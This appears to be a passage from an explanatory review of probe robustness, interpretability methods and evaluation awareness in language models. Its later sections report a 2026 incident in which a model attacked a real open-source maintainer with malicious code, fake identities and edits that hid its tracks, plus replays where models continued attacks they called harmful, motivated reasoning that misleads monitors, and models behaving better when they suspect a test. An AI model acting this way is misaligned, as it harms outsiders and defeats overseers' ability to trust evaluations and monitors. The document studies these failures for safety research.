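The overall error is a weighted average that includes several other tests and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The paper lists a weight of 50 for these false alarms and 5 for missed attacks, but its published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. A probe can therefore have an overall error below 3% and still miss a quarter of the attacks in one category.

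Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The new designs had nearly the same overall error when trained only on short prompts.

Multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become malicious over several messages, remained difficult to detect. The training data included synthetic conversations of this kind, yet the selected probe missed about twice as many as Flash did. It also missed 42% of requests reworded to hide their purpose, compared with 21% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues conclude that better probe design must be combined with more varied training data.

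They trained each design from 100 random seeds and kept the copy with the lowest error on validation data. Often another copy did much better on the test, so probes can be underspecified too. The choice of design still mattered far more. It lowered a typical copy's overall error from 6.4% to 2.5%, while choosing among seeds typically gained 0.3 percentage points.

Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. In a cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. One such cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

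A second check is valuable because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 short prompts are attacks. Given its error rates, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 700 harmless prompts, so only about one in nine flagged prompts would be an attack.

### Why the scores stop matching the answers

Long prompts dilute a signal that the probe can still detect in short ones. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) investigated why probes also fail when length is not the problem. They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer is right, keeping the number of training examples at 1,800 while making the training data less and less like the test data.

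To score a probe, they discarded the answers it rated most doubtful, a few at a time, and tracked the average quality of the rest. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) compares the area under this curve with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A perfect predictor scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a negative score means the predictor is worse than random. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets with short answers. The last column uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no training and so stays the same.

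| Probe's training data | Middle-layer probe | Final-layer probe | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe beat confidence only on data like its training data. Of the ten other trained methods in the comparison, only one beat confidence after any shift, by 0.02. These shifts were between whole datasets, which is a harder test than rewording prompts. On reworded prompts, causal variables had predicted errors more reliably than confidence did.

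When Stacey and colleagues trained new linear probes on each dataset separately, the probes worked well, so the activations still contained information about correctness. But the relation between the activations and correctness differed between datasets, which can make a probe fail on new data. For example, right answers to trivia questions might have high values along one direction, while right answers about a science passage have high values along another. A probe trained on trivia would then measure the wrong direction for the science passage. This is a concept shift if the activations are treated as the input.

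Design choices that looked unimportant on familiar data had large effects after a shift. Probes that averaged the activations over all the tokens of an answer scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.25 after a change of task, while probes that used only the last token scored 0.57 and 0.09. More elaborate probe architectures made little difference.

Stacey and colleagues also tested a safeguard that relies less on the probe as inputs become less familiar. Let R be the share of training examples whose activations are closer to the centre of the training data than the new input's are. The combined score gives the model's confidence a weight of R + 0.5, capped at 1, and gives the probe the rest. At R = 0.2, confidence gets 70% of the weight and the probe gets 30%. When R is 0.5 or higher, the score depends only on confidence.

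On short answers from Llama, this method scored 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 after the mildest shift and 0.57 after the others, the same as confidence alone. It makes the system more robust mainly by switching the probe off, which doesn't help with long answers, such as summaries, where confidence was no better than random. The middle-layer probe's score on long answers fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on shifted data. The drop was smaller when researchers graded the answers with a language model instead of an automatic score for factual consistency, so part of the apparent failure depends on how they define a right answer.

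### Reusing a probe on another model

Developers often replace their models, and an auditor would like to keep using a working probe when they do. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether this is possible with four base models of 7 to 32 billion weights. For each, Tsatsos trained a probe to detect harmful requests and applied it unchanged to two successors, the developer's chat model and a distilled model made by fine-tuning the base model on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

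In the successors, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes still ranked prompts about as well as before, with an AUC-ROC of 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models and changes of −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. A probe's score depends only on the part of the activations that lies along its weights, so changes in other directions don't affect it. If only the rotation mattered and the two classes formed round clouds, a rotation of θ would leave cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% at 30 degrees. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than cos θ in every case.

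These prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmless requests with harmful ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. A text-only classifier scored 0.728, well below the probes. The probes' lead was smaller on another collection, OR-Bench, where they scored between 0.669 and 0.840 on the base models, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier.

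The decision threshold carried over much less well than the ranking. Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, which received lower scores. At their default threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Ordinary instructions caused almost no false alarms, so testing only on everyday requests would have missed this problem. An auditor can apparently keep such a probe for a closely related successor model, but has to set the threshold again for each new kind of data.

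Probes don't transfer so directly between models from different developers. Even if two networks have the same number of activations in each layer, the individual numbers mean different things. Relative representations avoid this by describing an input through its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For anchors a_1 to a_k and activations h,

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a_1)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k))]

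Suppose two anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new input has (1, 1). Its angle to each anchor is 45 degrees. If another model has the same activations rotated by 90 degrees, the angles stay the same even though all the activations are different. A probe trained on the angles can therefore work on both models.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, joined the activations from all layers before computing the angles, which removes the need to find matching layers. In one test, they trained probes to predict from activations early in a solution whether the final answer would be right. The training data was MATH, a set of competition problems, and the test data was GSM8K, a set of school word problems. With the model unchanged, the AUC-ROC was 0.753 for probes on relative representations and 0.630 for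 ordinary probes. When the model changed as well, the relative probes still scored 0.705.

Relative probes did not outperform ordinary ones in every task. For unsafe responses, with the same model but prompts from a different collection, relative probes scored 0.779 and ordinary ones 0.783. Transfer to GPT-OSS-20B failed on mathematics, with an AUC-ROC of 0.524, although a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. As with the changes of dataset, the information was present but the old decision rule didn't fit it. Transfer also reduced performance more when the measure was how many positive cases the probes caught at a fixed 10% false alarm rate, which is closer to how a monitor works in practice.

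### Sparse autoencoder features as a remedy

An ordinary probe can combine thousands of activations, so it can fit quirks of its training data. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoder features would be better inputs. If one feature responds to harmful intent in general, a probe that relies on it should keep working when the wording changes.

Tests in 2025 did not support the idea that sparse autoencoder features help probes generalise to shifted data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on standard datasets and tested them on eight shifted ones. Some of the shifted datasets were in another language, and others altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes on autoencoder features (about 131,000 in total) often did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations. The features did help to reveal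 shortcuts in the data, but so did simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says its early results repeatedly favoured autoencoders until it looked for a stronger method to compare them with.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Linear probes again did better than autoencoder features, which was part of why the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

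One likely reason is that an autoencoder has a training distribution too, and training does little to encourage a separate feature for a concept that is rare in it. The role of its features can also change when the model changes. Tsatsos cites a study in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself, but one for a small Gemma model transferred poorly. In later work on three model families, features from the base model still mattered in the chat model but were active on different inputs.

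These results concern detection with labelled examples, where a linear probe is a strong baseline. SHIFT instead used autoencoder features to let a person find and delete a gender shortcut without any examples of the rare groups.

### Explanations of untrained networks

Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. It tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

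The proposed control is to run the same analysis on many random versions of the network. If B random versions give B scores, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

If seven of 100 random versions match or beat the trained network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Twenty versions are enough to get below that cutoff if none of them matches or beats the trained network, because p is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

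The paper applies this test to probes on BERT that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words go with which label. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed the test. A third set of probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The embeddings, the activations that first represent each word, already contained much of this information. By the last layers, probes on the trained model did clearly better than probes on versions whose later layers were random.

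As controls for other claims, researchers can randomise a single block to test what it contributes, shuffle the labels to see how well a probe fits noise, or compare the network with an earlier checkpoint. The paper also recommends reporting how much an explanation varies across seeds and datasets, and whether other explanations fit equally well. It argues against the objection that better methods will make such statistics unnecessary, because many improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's complexity, are in effect statistical controls.

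A probe that fails the comparison with random networks can still be useful as a monitor. A detector that relies on the words of a prompt can catch attacks, for example, although a text classifier could do the same without access to the model. Passing can show that training added something the probe reads, but it doesn't make the probe reliable on new data, because two explanations that both pass can still disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

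### Early warnings of failure in a robot

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested whether a probe could warn that a robot was about to fail. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a simulator, it succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts at five tasks with normal images, and in 17 when a black rectangle covered part of each image.

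Mahato and Ren trained a linear probe to pick out the last steps before a failure. Among steps from failed attempts with the rectangle, the probe had an AUC-ROC of 0.972. A comparison method that measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly scored 0.496, no better than guessing. On attempts where the camera image jittered, the same probe scored 0.689 without further training, so it was detecting more than the rectangle, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing. A third shift, in colour, caused no failures, so it provided no test of the probe.

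The 0.972 probably overstates how well the probe would do on new attempts. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have relied on similarities to its training data. It may also have tracked how far an attempt had progressed, because failures with no other visible cause were recorded as happening when time ran out.

Mahato and Ren then set the threshold so that 95% of scores on normal images fell below it. The probe still started an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt with normal images. Some of these may have been correct, since the robot had failed 43 of its 100 attempts with normal images in the main test. But an operator would have to respond to several warnings in an average attempt without knowing which were right. For a fairer test, Mahato and Ren propose using new starting positions and seeds, setting the threshold on separate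 data, and comparing the probe with a monitor that uses only the camera images. That comparison would show whether the activations add anything.

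## Models that behave differently in tests and in use

Before release, developers judge a large language model partly by placing it in staged situations and counting how often it misbehaves. Staged situations differ from real use, so using that count to predict behaviour after release is also prediction under distribution shift. Just as the pneumonia networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, a language model can sometimes detect that it is in a test, and it may then behave differently.

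### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, the institute gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The public cannot use the models in this configuration.

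In ten runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, the person who approves changes. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

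Nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often a fresh run would go wrong, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. But the model broke those limits in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, too. Nobody had instructed it either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them.

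### Replays with more evidence

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have acted as it did because it thought they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation for the institute.

During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited this summary. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then used each edited summary in two ways:

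1. They let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the results of its actions.
2. They asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. A section explicitly telling it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples (95% interval about 3% to 31%).

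A developer who used the model's answers to predict its behavior would have expected few attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training, which is meant to make the model act as intended, may generalize less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not test this because they lacked details of the training.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked after summaries for which they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

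The researchers also examined the arguments models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence E should change the odds:

new odds of "simulated" = old odds × P(E | simulated) / P(E | real)

For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. But human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files. If the file is equally likely whether the maintainer is a human or an AI agent, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the file should not change the odds that the maintainer is an AI agent.

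Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument and counted how often they appeared in the models' answers. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than any other model, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make it acceptable to continue the task. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning. The count may be biased because the maintainer was real, and invalid arguments for that true conclusion may have been harder to recognise.

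Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic had a similar incident with Mythos 5, and its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made the actions look justified. In many of the replayed attacks, a monitor would have found no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacks included it.

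### One hundred simulated exercises

To find out whether the incident was a freak event, the same researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each had a permitted target and an opportunity to attack an outsider instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its reasoning when it did not go ahead:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
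|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Two models with the same rate can call for different predictions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult. It might attack an easier target, and a more capable successor with the same disposition might also attack. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because it often ran out of room for text before the exercise ended.

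Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the models improved because they were trained better or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

### Two kinds of awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish it from simulation awareness, the recognition that the people or services in a task are not real. Simulation awareness can lead a test to overestimate danger, because a model that thinks its target is simulated may attack more readily than it would in real use. If the model instead thinks someone is checking its alignment, it may behave better than usual, so the test underestimates the danger.

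In the 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. This makes Astra's 32% attack rate hard to interpret, although the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the target was real.

A model can also be wrong about being in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Because models can make this mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important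 evidence even when the model says the test is simulated.

Mythos 5 mentioned unprompted in only 2% of its runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing 45% of the time. The 45% may include runs where the model had recognized the test without saying so, but the question could also have prompted the idea. Newer Anthropic models raised the possibility unprompted much more often.

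### Why a low rate in tests predicts less

Let a be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those runs and r₀ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

r = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

Suppose a model never misbehaves on tasks it classifies as likely tests and misbehaves on 10% of other tasks. If it classifies 95% of test tasks this way, its measured rate of misbehavior is 0.5%. If it classifies only 1% of real tasks this way, its rate in use is 9.9%, about 20 times as high. If it instead classified only 2% of test tasks this way, the measured rate would be 9.8%, close to the rate in use.

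Running more tests helps less than usual when a model often suspects it is being tested. If it suspects this in 95% of 300 runs, only 15 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion. Even if it behaves well in all 15, its true rate of misbehavior when it suspects nothing could be as high as 18% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

A developer could compare the runs in which the model says it suspects a test with those in which it doesn't, but the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, a model is more likely to suspect a test when the scenario is contrived, and a contrived scenario may also offer a more obvious opportunity to misbehave. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

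Good test results are less informative about how a model will behave in use when the model is highly aware that it is being tested. For example, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had affected their behaviour. High awareness does not show that a model would behave badly in use, because better training could make a model both safer and better at recognising tests.

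A tester can bring out conditional misalignment by adding the right cue. With evaluation awareness, signs of a test prompt the good behaviour, so the tester has to remove them instead.

### Replaying real conversations

One response is to make tests resemble use so closely that the model has little to detect. OpenAI calls its version production evaluations. In outline, the method has three steps:

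1. Take past conversations between users and an existing model, and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Delete one of the old model's replies and have the new model write a replacement.
3. Grade the replacements for a chosen kind of bad behaviour, such as deception, and use its rate as a forecast for the new model after release.

After release, developers can grade a sample of real replies in the same way and compare the rates. As with the image classifiers, the size of the error matters as well as the ranking.

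Replaying real prompts to a new model removes one source of shift but leaves others. The earlier replies in each conversation came from the old model, and the conversation might have gone differently if the new model had written them. Users also ask for different things when they have a more capable model. Finally, replays are likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 replays have only about a 10% chance of including a case.

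Agents are harder to test this way because they act as well as write. A new model may open a file or visit a page that the old one never did, so the tester has to make up the result. The replays of the July incident began from a summary of a real transcript, but the simulator supplied everything that happened next. GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of those results. They are still working to make the simulation more realistic.

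### Reading or changing the representation of a test

The other response is to check the model's activations for signs that it recognizes a test, because its written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of its thinking. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

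A researcher could train a probe for evaluation awareness, but it would need labelled examples and could fail on unfamiliar prompts. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in May 2026, describes activations in ordinary text instead. A sparse autoencoder passes activations through a list of features that someone then has to interpret, whereas this method passes them through a written description:

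1. Record the activations h at one point while the model processes a prompt.
2. Give h to a second language model, which writes a short description of it.
3. Give only the description to a third model, which tries to rebuild the original activations as ĥ.
4. Train the second and third models to make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

A useful description has to distinguish these activations from others. Suppose a model is working on an unusually tidy software task, and its activations represent a suspicion that the task is a test. A description that mentions this suspicion should allow a better reconstruction of the activations than "a software task" would. Researchers don't have to choose "being tested" as a concept in advance, as they would for a probe.

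But the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, and a description can help with that even if some of its details are false. The second model might add something that usually accompanies such activations but is absent in this case. The two models might also come to use words in ways that carry information between them but that people misread. A plausible description is therefore a hypothesis that needs a separate test.

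Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions suggested that in some cases the model represented that it was being evaluated without saying so, and the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. A tester could remove the signs of a test from the prompt to see whether the description changes, or alter the activations to see whether the behaviour changes.

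To alter them, researchers can compute a direction v that points from real conversations towards tests, in the same way as a persona vector, and replace each activation h with

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. If bad behaviour becomes more common, and equally large changes in random directions have no such effect, the good results probably depended in part on recognising the test. The opposite result is harder to read. The model may behave well regardless, or v may have missed part of how it represents a test. The direction can also pick up other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as length or subject, so the altered model may not behave like an unsuspecting one.

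### Two laboratories change their aims

Researchers do not need a complete account of how a model works to detect whether it internally represents a situation as a likely test. Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards limited, practical goals like this one.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had changed its approach over the previous year. It had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering, which tries to work out a network's full mechanism, to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether the development of artificial general intelligence goes well, favours those where it has an advantage over other researchers, and measures progress by experiment. In an earlier practical test, the same laboratory's sparse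 autoencoders had performed worse than plain linear probes.

Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main applied goals are to detect misalignment that a model does not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

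The incidents of 2026 were one reason for the change. Investigating an incident often requires knowing what a model was representing when it acted, or which detail of the situation drove its decision, and Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. Another reason is that written reasoning has become a weaker source of evidence. The team also wants to predict how training will shape the alignment of models that don't exist yet.

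One reason to continue full reverse-engineering is that practical tools could miss a failure whose trigger nobody has thought of. A probe for deception can find only what someone trained it to find, and replaying conversations reveals only the behaviour that those conversations provoke. Proofs about a network's behaviour also require a nearly complete explanation of the network, because whoever writes the proof must assume the worst about every unexplained part.

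New evidence also suggests that the task may be easier than researchers had thought. Many had turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), working at the company Goodfire, found that neurons in language models are sparse, meaning that only a small part of their activity matters. They also found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and help predict when they will fire. If that holds for the largest models, researchers could start from the neurons themselves instead of training a separate dictionary of features. They would still have to work out how millions of neurons combine to produce a decision such as the one Mythos 5 made in July.
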